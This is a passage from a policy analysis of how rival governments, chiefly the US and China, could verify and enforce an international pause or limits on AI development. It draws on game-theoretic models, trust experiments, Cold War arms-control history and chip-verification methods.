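A cap on computing power is the clearest limit, but the parties must still define what counts toward it. Developers estimate the operations in a basic training run by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 1.5 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^23 operations, which is under a cap of 10^24. Suppose the developer then spends another 3 × 10^23 having the model produce practice answers to learn from. If the agreement counts this step, the total is 1.2 × 10^24, which exceeds the cap. The parties would also have to decide whether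 to add together several smaller runs that contribute to one model.

Tests of dangerous capabilities come closer to measuring what the parties fear, but the results depend on the tester. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks. One government could therefore honestly report that a system was safe while another, trying harder, found that it was not.

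Banning a particular use of AI can provide the kind of simple line that Schelling described. Diplomats and researchers often call something the parties rule out completely a red line. One example is a rule that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Even then, the parties could disagree about whether a human is in control if an officer has two minutes to approve what an AI system recommends. A red line can also apply to a capability, but it then depends on tests of whether a system has that capability.

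Incident notices require the least restraint because each side only has to tell the other what went wrong. Bucknall and colleagues recommend a common definition of an "AI incident", and say the rules would need to specify how serious an incident must be before it is reported, and to whom. Without such rules, a government that reported only major accidents might look dishonest to one that expected to hear about every malfunction.

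Which of these works best depends on the purpose. A cap on computing power could define a pause, and capability tests could help adjust the cap as technology changes. Incident notices are a more realistic start for governments that aren't ready to slow down.

### Can rivals share safety research without helping each other race?

Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in joint safety research. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets, or give someone an opportunity for sabotage. They judge two areas to be more suitable than the rest:

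- **Verification methods.** A method that confirms how much computing power a training run used is unlikely to help anyone build a better model. A rival could hide a flaw in a shared tool and use it to fake compliance, so they suggest developing such tools openly and rewarding people who find flaws.
- **Shared protocols.** Common safety procedures mostly write down what both sides already know.

The paper describes shared infrastructure and joint evaluations as harder areas for cooperation. A shared computing cluster could also be used to train dangerous systems, and a technique for revealing a model's hidden abilities could help a rival improve its own model. These are expert judgments about relative risk, and the paper does not compare the areas' benefits.

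The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

An AI pause that allowed safety research but banned capability research would be harder to define. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it to make models safer, but it also makes them more capable, so one laboratory could call an experiment safety research while another called the same experiment capability research.

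Even a small overlap between safety and capabilities research could matter in a long pause. If safety research advanced capabilities at a tenth of the normal pace, a 36-month pause would still bring 3.6 months of ordinary progress. In Gan's main scenario, the leader starts six months ahead, so a follower would close more than half the gap if it made this progress and the leader did not.

A pause probably cannot separate the two kinds of research by their purpose. It could limit the size of experiments instead, allowing any research that used less than a set amount of computing power. The two sides could also share their results, so that neither gained much on the other. But sharing would spread any advance in capabilities, so it would protect the balance between the two sides but weaken the pause somewhat.

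### When is it useful to leave terms vague?

Governments sometimes leave a term vague on purpose because they could not reach an agreement otherwise. Postponing the hardest question lowers the stakes of the first bargain, so by Fearon's argument each side has less reason to hold out. Negotiators also cannot define technology that nobody has invented. In 1972 Moscow would not accept all the limits on future missile defenses that Washington wanted, and there might have been no treaty if Washington had insisted. The two sides limited the systems they had and left the rest for later.

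That vagueness did little harm for more than ten years, because neither country was close to building a defense in space. It became a problem when one side wanted to test the disputed technology. With AI, the problem could arise much sooner. Diplomatic statements in 2026 left "super intelligence" undefined. Rivals can agree on an undefined term only until one of them is about to build something it might cover.

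A vague agreement needs a way to settle terms later. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss ambiguous situations, and in 1978 the commission agreed on what it meant to test an interceptor "in an ABM mode". But it did not resolve the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the United States raised there in 1983. In January 1987 the two governments set up a working group in Geneva to discuss what the treaty permitted, but the Federation of American Scientists reported that the group had made no progress.

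What the parties may do while they disagree affects how willing they are to resolve the dispute. Nitze held that the treaty did not limit testing of new devices until the two countries agreed on which ones counted as components. That gave the United States, which wanted to test, little reason to settle the question. An AI agreement could instead ban any disputed activity until the parties agree to allow it, so the side that wants to proceed would have to negotiate. The other side could then block harmless work by refusing to agree, so the ban would need a time limit or a narrow scope.

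## Can cooperation start with small risks and grow?

Clear terms help two governments recognize cheating, but neither can know in advance whether the other will cheat. If they start with the full agreement, the first betrayal may do all the damage. They could instead start with a small commitment, and each go further only if the other keeps its word.

### Dividing a bargain into parts

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined two people who each promise to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. Whoever pays first risks being the only donor. If they take turns paying small amounts, each risks only one installment at a time, and each has a reason to pay because the other's next installment depends on it. Parties who have only one thing to trade can therefore create a series of dealings by dividing the bargain into parts.

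If two states with Gan's payoffs divide their bargain into ten equal steps, each payoff in a step is a tenth of its usual size.

| | Whole bargain at once | One of ten equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| What a cheat gains immediately (T − C) | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| What the cheating costs a state that would otherwise have raced (R − S) | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| What each later round of restraint is worth (C − R) | 1.5 | 0.15 |
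| Cheating threshold | 0.32 | 0.32 |

With equal steps, if a partner cheats at once, the other side loses 0.04 instead of 0.4. But the steps don't make cheating less attractive. The cheating threshold stays at 0.32, because the gain from cheating and the value of later cooperation shrink by the same proportion.

Growing steps do change the incentive, because a cheat gives up larger benefits later for a small gain now. Suppose each step is g times as large as the last:

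1. The next step counts for d × g instead of d, where d is the continuation probability.
2. Complying is at least as good as cheating when d × g ≥ 0.32.
3. If each step is half as large again as the last, g is 1.5, and d must be at least 0.21.

The threshold is lower only while the stakes are growing. Once they level off, g is 1 and the threshold returns to 0.32. Growth therefore makes cooperation easier to sustain during the early steps, but not during the largest ones.

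Cooperation can break down from the start if both states know which step is the last. If the tenth step is the last, each state expects the other to cheat then, so neither has a reason to cooperate at the ninth, and the same reasoning leads both to cheat from the first. People move towards this reasoning gradually. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that participants in games of fixed length learned to cooperate up to a certain round, and that the first betrayal came earlier as they gained experience. An AI agreement built in steps should therefore end in a continuing obligation, with no final concession after which the parties owe each other nothing.

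The calculation also assumes that a side that cheats can break only the current step. That is roughly true when each step destroys something slow to rebuild, such as a warhead, but less true of AI. If two governments each switch off another tenth of their AI chips at every step, a state that secretly restarts all of them after the ninth step breaks nine steps at once. Its rival then loses 0.36 on the same scale, instead of 0.04.

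### How small stakes can expose a cheat

Small steps also let each side learn about the other. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), Watson modeled two partners who jointly decide how much is at stake over time. Either can betray the other at any point. Some partners do best by cooperating indefinitely, while others will eventually betray their partner, and neither knows which kind the other is.

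In the 2002 model, two cooperative partners who start small enough can reach lasting cooperation, however pessimistic they are about each other at first. Under the most efficient arrangements, the two kinds of partner reveal themselves quickly. They do so more slowly under the 1999 model's stricter condition, which allows for partners who renegotiate as they learn.

A partner who intends to cheat can take a small gain now or wait for a larger one, and the choice depends on how fast the stakes grow. With Gan's payoffs, a government that sees only a 25% chance of each step being followed by another will not keep an agreement whose stakes stay the same.

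| Growth from one step to the next | Continuation probability needed to keep the early steps | What this government does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | Cheats on the first step |
| 20% | 0.27 | Cheats on the first step |
| 50% | 0.21 | Complies until the stakes level off, then cheats |

If the stakes grow slowly, this government will reveal itself by breaking the agreement early, while little is at risk. Fast growth makes the early steps easy to keep, so the government behaves well until the largest one, and its rival learns nothing from its early conduct.

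### Osgood's unilateral first moves

Watson's partners set the stakes together, but Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, designed a method for rivals who could not yet agree on anything. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962).

One side announces a small conciliatory step and invites the rival to respond with a step of its own choosing. It carries out its own step on schedule whether or not the rival responds. If the rival does respond, the next step can carry more risk. If the rival takes advantage, the initiator retaliates just enough to show that the rival gains nothing by it, and then tries again. No step may leave the initiator unable to defend itself.

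Osgood explained the idea at Harvard in October 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he saw hope in the arms race because the great powers were already used to responding to each other's moves, so they might also match each other's steps to reduce tension.

Osgood hoped that the steps would also build trust by changing how the rivals saw each other. But a government can use the method even if its view of the rival never changes, because it never risks more than it can bear to lose.

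### What the experiments found

Psychologists tested Osgood's method, GRIT, by having people play a prisoner's dilemma against a programmed opponent. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds each. The GRIT program stated its general intentions, announced its moves and sometimes retaliated. Players cooperated more with it than with a Tit for Tat program that made no announcements, a program that made deceitful announcements, or one that cooperated half the time. The difference disappeared towards the end, when all four programs cooperated consistently and made no announcements.

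People might exploit an opponent who commits first. Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, tested this with 96 participants, some of whom chose after seeing the opponent's move. In the middle ten rounds, even these participants cooperated more with the GRIT program than with one that cooperated half the time. This time the difference lasted through the final ten rounds, when the opponent always cooperated and never retaliated.

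In another experiment, 48 people received one of two handwritten notes or none. Both notes helped, but the one that promised cooperation outright worked better than the one that offered it only if the recipient cooperated too. These studies support announcing a conciliatory move and making it without waiting for the other side to move. They are weaker evidence for raising the stakes gradually, because GRIT's announcements may account for much of its success.

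An experiment at Renmin University of China in 2010 isolated the effect of the stakes on cooperation. Its 256 participants were split into groups of four and could not communicate. In each period, every member received 20 points and chose whether to put a set amount, the stake, into a common pool. If all four contributed, each got back double the stake. If anyone refused, those who had contributed lost their stake. Members learned only whether everyone had contributed, and did not know future stakes.

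The table shows the three main schedules. In two of the 18 sessions the highest stake was 12 instead of 14.

| Schedule | Stake in periods 1–6 | Stake in periods 7–12 | Groups that succeeded in the last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| High from the start | 14 | 14 | 3 of 18 |
| Low, then a sudden jump | 2 | 14 | 6 of 18 |
| Gradual increase | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 14 | 11 of 18 |

Starting with small stakes helped cooperation a little, and raising the stakes slowly helped much more. When the experimenters then mixed the players into new groups, those whose stakes had risen slowly were at first 12 percentage points more likely to contribute. They became less willing when their new partners did not contribute.

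This was an assurance game. Nobody could gain by refusing if the other three contributed, so the gradual schedule only had to build confidence. In a prisoner's dilemma it also has to overcome the temptation to defect, and the results are weaker. In an experiment published in 2006, Andreoni and Samuelson had pairs play the dilemma twice and varied how a fixed total stake was divided between the two rounds. Putting the smaller stake first worked best overall, but cooperation was still low in a high-stakes second round. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson later let players divide the stakes themselves and found that they could learn to start small on their own.

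In other tests, one player could entrust money to another. *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (Kurzban, Rigdon and colleagues, 2008) compared investments that had to grow with three alternatives: a single investment, investments that had to shrink, and investments of any size. The results were mixed.

*Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) offers a reason why gradual steps help in some cases and not others. The experiment involved 684 students, and each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. In each round, a sender decided whether to trust a receiver, who could return the trust or keep most of the money. Senders could choose low, medium or high trust in the gradual version, but only high trust or none in the all-or-nothing version. One receiver in eight was a computer that always returned trust.

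The figures below show how much of the possible joint gain the players achieved, from 0% (the result with no trust) to 100% (full cooperation).

| Conditions | Gradual | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 33% | 46% |
| Betrayal costs the sender more | 27% | 31% |
| Returned trust earns the sender less | 38% | 38% |
| Returned trust earns less, and three receivers in eight always cheat | 13% | 1% |

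Only the first and last differences were statistically significant. When cheats were common and trust earned little, few senders would risk high trust, so small steps were the only way to begin. In the basic version, many senders would have risked it, and small steps just delayed the larger gains. Kartal and colleagues also observed that receivers tended to be more trustworthy when trust was all-or-nothing.

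Washington and Beijing look more like the last row than the first, since each suspects the other and a failed agreement could do great harm. That favors starting small. But the joint gain in that row was only 13%, so cooperation was still uncommon even when small steps made it possible.

### Kennedy's steps in 1963

President Kennedy knew Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*. The events of 1963 are the best-known example of Osgood's method.

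- **June 10.** Kennedy called for a new attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Moscow soon stopped jamming most Western broadcasts.
- **June 20.** The two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link for use in a crisis, later known as the hotline.
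- **August 5.** The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.
- **October.** Kennedy approved sales of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

The order of events fits Osgood's theory, but politics had begun to change before the first step. Kennedy announced in his speech that the three governments had already agreed to hold test ban talks in Moscow. In *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations*, Freeman (2025) lists three developments often used to explain why the superpowers became willing to reassure each other: they had reached rough military parity, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both publics, and both saw Mao's China as a possible threat.

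The earlier test moratorium also began with a unilateral Soviet announcement that the other side matched, but it collapsed in 1961. The second attempt came after the missile crisis, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which avoided the dispute over inspections that had held up the earlier talks.

Kennedy's steps probably helped both governments act on interests they already shared. The Belfer Center emphasizes that mistrust distorted how each side saw the other's proposals, and a public promise not to test first was hard to dismiss as a trick. But the steps did not keep growing, and both countries went on testing underground and building missiles.

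### The nuclear cuts of 1991–92

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, along with a one-year halt to nuclear testing. In January 1992, Bush and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, announced further cuts.

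These exchanges covered thousands of weapons and needed no treaty. They show that a government's large unilateral move can get a quick response, but they aren't evidence for starting small, because Bush began with one of the largest cuts of the nuclear age.

The politics had also changed far more than in 1963. The Cold War was ending, the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe had dissolved, and many short-range weapons had lost their purpose. After a failed coup in Moscow in August, American officials worried that the Soviet government might lose control of its warheads. Both governments therefore had their own reasons to bring the weapons home, and neither would have gained much by cheating and keeping them. This resembles the basic version of the trust experiment, where the risk was low enough to skip the small steps.

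The cuts had no inspection system, and American officials later said that Russia had not carried out all its promises. A few hundred hidden artillery shells could not have given Russia a decisive advantage, so this was tolerable, but a hidden AI project might give a developer or state such an advantage.

### A possible ladder for AI

An AI agreement could begin with exchanges that restrain neither side and end with limits on development. The four steps below illustrate how the stakes might rise.

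| Step | What each side does | What it risks | When to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident notices | Reports serious AI accidents through an agreed channel | Embarrassment, and clues about its weaknesses | Both have reported incidents promptly, including some the other had not noticed |
| 2. Shared tests | Runs agreed safety tests on its own systems and exchanges results | Clues about what its systems can do | Both can repeat each other's methods on systems they have access to |
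| 3. Declared data centers | Lists its large data centers and their computing power | Helping a rival plan sabotage | The lists match what each side knows from its own intelligence |
| 4. Inspected limits | Caps its AI training and admits inspectors | Falling behind a rival that cheats | The cap tightens in stages |

Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* recommends starting with small risks. It proposes technical exchanges on safety evaluation, exercises in which both countries practice responding to system failures, shared terminology, and ways to communicate about incidents whose cause is unclear. These measures would be useful even if the two governments cooperated no further, because an AI malfunction could be mistaken for an attack.

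The same step can be much riskier for one side than for the other. Freeman rates talks on guidelines for military AI as low-risk for China. For the United States, seeking an agreement on military AI would be a high risk, because it could look like a retreat from years of restrictions on technology exports. Freeman also notes that the stronger side usually has to move first. If that is the United States, a notice of an accident is a better first step than a proposal on military AI.

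The largest gap is between the third and fourth steps. A government could complete the notices, tests and declarations without slowing its AI development, but inspected limits would suddenly require it to give up something valuable. In the Renmin experiment, groups that faced a sudden jump succeeded about half as often as those that moved up gradually. The first cap could therefore be higher than any training run either side had planned, so that inspectors could begin work before the limit constrained anyone. The cap could then come down in small stages.

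### Does good conduct at low stakes predict anything?

A government planning a breakout would probably still report its accidents, since doing so gives up little and makes it look reliable. Similarly, Kartal and colleagues predicted that an untrustworthy receiver in their trust game may reciprocate low trust to build a reputation, then cheat as soon as the stakes rise. In the first rounds of their basic gradual version, human receivers reciprocated low trust 59% of the time, medium trust 29% and high trust 24%.

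People may also judge how large a stake is by comparing it with others. *Cooperative Behavior When the Stakes Are Large* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) studied a television game show in which pairs played a form of prisoner's dilemma for more than $20,000 on average. Contestants cooperated surprisingly often over sums that were large in ordinary life but small by the standards of the show. Two governments might likewise keep an agreement about damaging AI accidents because the stakes look small compared with control of superintelligence.

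Cooperation on small risks is therefore poor evidence of how a rival will act when the stakes are high, but it can still change what the rival is able to do, whatever its motives. A list of one side's data centers gives the other somewhere to start looking for a breakout, and agreed tests and definitions make it less likely to misinterpret what it finds.

### What if the rival is only waiting?

A patient rival could keep every early promise and cheat when the stakes were highest, but its restraint until then would benefit the other side. In the ten equal steps, the other side gains 9 × 0.15, or 1.35, more from nine rounds of restraint than from nine rounds of racing. It loses 0.04 if the rival cheats on the tenth.

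The rival can do more damage if the steps grow. Suppose ten steps add up to the same total, but each is 50% larger than the one before. The tenth then contains about a third of the whole bargain, and the victim loses about 0.14 if the rival cheats on it. The first nine steps are still worth about 0.99 more than racing, so the victim comes out ahead even if the rival planned all along to cheat on the tenth.

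Two things could reverse that result. If the early steps bring no restraint, as with incident notices, the victim gains little while the rival waits. If the final betrayal is decisive, years of earlier benefits would not make up for it. Starting small therefore works best when the early steps already slow dangerous development and the last step never leaves either side unable to recover.

### Could AI advance faster than the agreement?

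Each side needs time to see whether the other has kept one promise before making a larger one of its own. A decisive technology could arrive before all four steps are complete. The table shows the chance of completing them in time, assuming the technology has the same chance of arriving each month if it hasn't already arrived.

| When a decisive technology has an even chance of having arrived | Four steps of one year each | Four steps of three months each |
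|---|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 25% | 71% |
| Within 5 years | 57% | 87% |
| Within 10 years | 76% | 93% |

Moving quickly from small risks to large ones helps most when a decisive technology is close, but it leaves less time to catch a cheat. It also gives a cheat more reason to wait, because the stakes will soon be much higher. Governments that expect such a technology within two years cannot test each other's conduct slowly and still have a good chance of reaching real limits in time.

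They could save time by taking the first three steps together. None of them requires either side to slow its AI development, so there is little reason to wait a year between them. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty eight weeks after Kennedy's speech, and in 1991 Gorbachev answered Bush in eight days. Both cases suggest governments can move quickly once they want an agreement. The two sides would then reserve the slow increases for the limits, where a betrayal could do the most harm.

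## Can cheating be found in time, at a cost both sides accept?

A cap on AI training won't deter cheating if a breach would go unnoticed. The usual cautionary example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but gave nobody the right to inspect. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

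The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and then expanded its germ weapons program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned how large the program was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

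Inspectors might have missed it too, since germ research needs little space and looks much like medical research. But without them, a government that wanted the weapons risked almost nothing by signing. The truth took 17 years to come out, which would be too slow for AI, where a breakout might take only a year.

### How likely does discovery have to be?

Gan asks how much monitoring an AI pause needs and whether two governments would pay for it. In the main example, the governments agree to stop capability research for 36 months. One country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to overtake the leader if the leader made no further progress. Both countries pay for monitoring in advance, and then each secretly chooses whether to comply.

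If the follower cheats, the monitors have the same chance each month of finding out. A leader that learns of the breakout within 12 months resumes development, and both countries get the race payoff, R. Otherwise the follower gets the breakout payoff, T. Let P be the chance that the leader finds out in time:

1. Cheating is worth 1.0 × P + 3.2 × (1 − P), or 3.2 − 2.2P.
2. Complying is worth 2.5.
3. The two are equal when P = 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%.

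This is the same cheating threshold, (T − C) / (T − R), applied to the chance of timely discovery instead of the chance of another round.

A follower that attempted a breakout anyway would succeed 68% of the time. This risk is tolerable if the follower weighs the payoffs as Gan assumes, because it has no reason to try. The risk is much less tolerable if the follower wants control more than its rival thinks, or if one of its agencies acts without permission. If a breakout were worth 10 instead of 3.2, the chance of discovery would have to be 83% to deter the follower.

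### What will both sides pay?

Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of discoveries per month while a rival is cheating.

1. Over a response window of w months, the chance that nobody discovers the breakout is e^(−mw).
2. Deterrence requires this chance to be at most 1.5 / 2.2, or 68%, so mw must be at least 0.383.
3. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032. At that rate, a discovery takes 31 months on average.
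4. Gan sets the price of monitoring at 27 × m for each country, so this much costs 0.86.

Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it can pay 0.86 and still be better off by 0.64. Neither would pay more than 1.5, which buys about 0.056 discoveries per month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.056 gives a critical window of 6.9 months. If the follower could overtake the leader in less than 6.9 months, deterring it would cost more than the agreement was worth, and both would refuse to pay.

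Even if the two governments spent the whole 1.5 on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would still succeed about half the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would cost 5.2, more than three times what either country gains. At Gan's prices, they can afford enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, but not enough to ensure that it fails.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

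The pause in Gan's model stops capability research but lets both countries keep installing chips. Computing power doubles every six months. Research speeds up with the square root of computing power, so the speed each country could reach doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause is just as far behind as it was when the pause began, but it has many more chips to catch up with.

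| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to overtake | Cost of enough monitoring | What remains of the 1.5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The window shrinks to the critical 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, the two countries could still deter cheating, but neither would find it worthwhile.

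A fixed detection standard can therefore become inadequate without anyone noticing. Monitors who always discovered a breakout within ten months would be fast enough on the first day of the pause. A year later, the follower could overtake the leader in 8.6 months, so the warning would come too late.

The date depends heavily on the terms of the agreement and on how fast computing power grows:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
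|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The victim needs one month to resume development | 14.8 |
| The victim needs two months to resume development | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, which leaves each country with more to spend on monitoring and less to gain by cheating. The 31.8-month figure comes from the length of the pause, because after that point the leader is due to resume work before a follower could overtake it.

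Plan A proposes a 60-month pause, from 2035 to 2040. On Gan's numbers, the pause could last that long only if monitoring became cheaper or faster along the way. Governments could also slow the growth of computing power, one of the two inputs that move Gan's date most. Two of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares include caps on chip production.

### What if the rivals are more alike?

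In Gan's main example, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas. The follower has fewer of these ideas left to absorb as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. A follower with more computing power can rely on its own research, which does not slow down in the same way.

| Rival | Window at the start | Last month in which both would cooperate |
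|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, 81% of progress from the leader's ideas | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| Six months behind, 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| Six months behind, 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| Six months behind, same computing power, none from the leader's ideas | 4.4 months | Never |
| Equal in capability and computing power, a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 months | 12.4 |
| Equal in capability and computing power, a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 months | Never |

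Deterring the follower that has as much computing power as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the leader and this follower could at least begin an agreement.

When two rivals are exactly equal, whichever one cheats is immediately ahead. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would be enough. An agreement is possible only if a cheater must build a long lead before the lead is of any use.

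Cooperation also lasts longer when the follower expects a larger share of control. If the leader expects 55% of control instead of half, whether the two sides pause or race, the follower has less to lose by cheating, and cooperation ends at month 10.8. If the leader expects only 45%, cooperation lasts until month 25.7. A leader that wants a long pause may therefore have to offer its rival better terms.

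Leaders can also gain time by guarding their research. If ideas reach the follower at half the rate, it takes 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12.

### How much of this rests on assumptions?

Gan chose most of the numbers to illustrate the argument, including each country's payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the leader's 12-month window for a secret advance. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project. The 81% share is the value that makes the model fit those judgments, and nobody has measured it.

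The payoffs also assume lower catastrophe risks than those in Gan's simulations of AI development. With the simulated risks, cooperation is possible only between month 6.1, when the leader's threat to resume development becomes believable, and month 10.4. In a version where a race carries a 28% risk of catastrophe, the pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost immediately.

The model leaves out false alarms. Real monitors would sometimes accuse a country that was complying, and a leader that acted on the accusation would restart the race needlessly. Gan also assumes that resuming development in time fully restores the leader's position.

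The dates are therefore not forecasts. The shrinking window is a more robust result, because it appears in every version that starts with a window. It requires only that computing power keeps growing while capabilities stay the same, and that a secret program could use the extra chips.

### What can governments check?

Gan's price and monthly chance of discovery represent real inspectors, satellites and devices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Governments must confirm that each side used its declared computing power the way it said it did, and that it has no large stock of undeclared chips.

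Most of this work concerns chips, because AI models are hard to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and describes verifying computing power as more promising.

The table combines assessments by Baker and colleagues with those of Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

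| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data centers | Where a state says its chips are | Ready, but only as good as the checks on it |
| Chip counts | Whether a building holds the chips on the list | Feasible once both sides agree on a registry |
| Inspectors on site | What equipment is present and whether it is running | Familiar from nuclear treaties, but weak on what a chip has computed |
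| Satellites and spying | Large sites, and sometimes secret plans | In use for decades, with uncertain results for AI |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know about a breach | Could start soon, with unclear effectiveness |
| Devices attached to chips | Whether data traffic and power use match the declared work | Needs development, though some versions could fit existing chips |
| Features inside chips | A protected record of what the chip did | Some exist, but new ones would take years to spread |

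#### Finding and counting chips

*How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research group Epoch AI used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch looked only for large sites and identified the buildings that house about 15% of the total. Satellite images reliably reveal data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

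New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The parties to an agreement could track each chip from the factory to a registered data center.

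Once inside, inspectors could check each chip's unique identifier against a list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds a second check, in which inspectors compare the electricity the declared chips should draw with what the building uses.

#### Finding out what the chips did

Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could tell one type of missile from another by its neutron emissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where no comparable measurement exists. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has run a shopping website.

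Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, point out another difference: inspectors can schedule nuclear visits based on how long a state would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, but nobody can yet predict AI progress well enough to do the same. This is also a problem for Gan's response window.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that inspectors continuously monitor declared data centers. They would measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If these checks were not good enough, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This last resort needs no new technology, but the owner would lose all use of the chips.

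#### Finding secret research

Intelligence agencies would look for activity that inspectors don't see. American and Soviet treaties from 1972 onwards accepted such monitoring and barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar tools. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programs, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with much of a physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. The Soviet biological weapons program suggests that an insider can be very valuable but may take a long time to come forward.

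#### Do weak methods add up?

No single method has to be very good if several work independently. If three independent methods each have a 15% chance of revealing a breakout in time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85³, or 39%, which is above Gan's 32%. If a breakout were worth 10, six independent methods would each need a 26% chance to reach the required 83% together.

Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification follow this logic. Two use devices attached to chips, one uses features inside the chips, and three rely on people, through interviews, a whistleblower program and spying. The three that rely on people may be less independent than they look, because a government that trusted only a few loyal officials with its secret would weaken all three at once.

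### Hardware that enforces the rules

Some researchers want to build verification and enforcement of the agreement into the AI hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a second processor, mounted with each AI chip in a sealed case. This "guarantee processor" could produce trustworthy reports of what the chip has done and block work that broke the rules, such as a training run above an agreed size or one that continued before the developer had passed a required safety test. If someone opened the case, the device would disable itself.

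The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties could change the rules later by jointly approving a software update. They could then tighten a cap on computing power as training became more efficient, without replacing the chips. Blocking a breach also changes Gan's problem, because the parties don't have to detect a breakout in time if the hardware prevents it.

Neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a lock that the other had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest three ways around this:

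- **Review an existing design.** This is the quickest route, but commercial security features may not withstand attack by a government.
- **Design a new one together.** Each side would have to justify every choice, which makes a hidden weakness harder to slip in.
- **Use two processors.** Each side makes one, and the device works only if both give the same output.

The parties would also have to watch the factories. In one of Aarne and Petrie's examples, testers take apart one finished device in every thousand. If somebody had tampered with a thousand devices, the testers would have a 63% chance of picking at least one.

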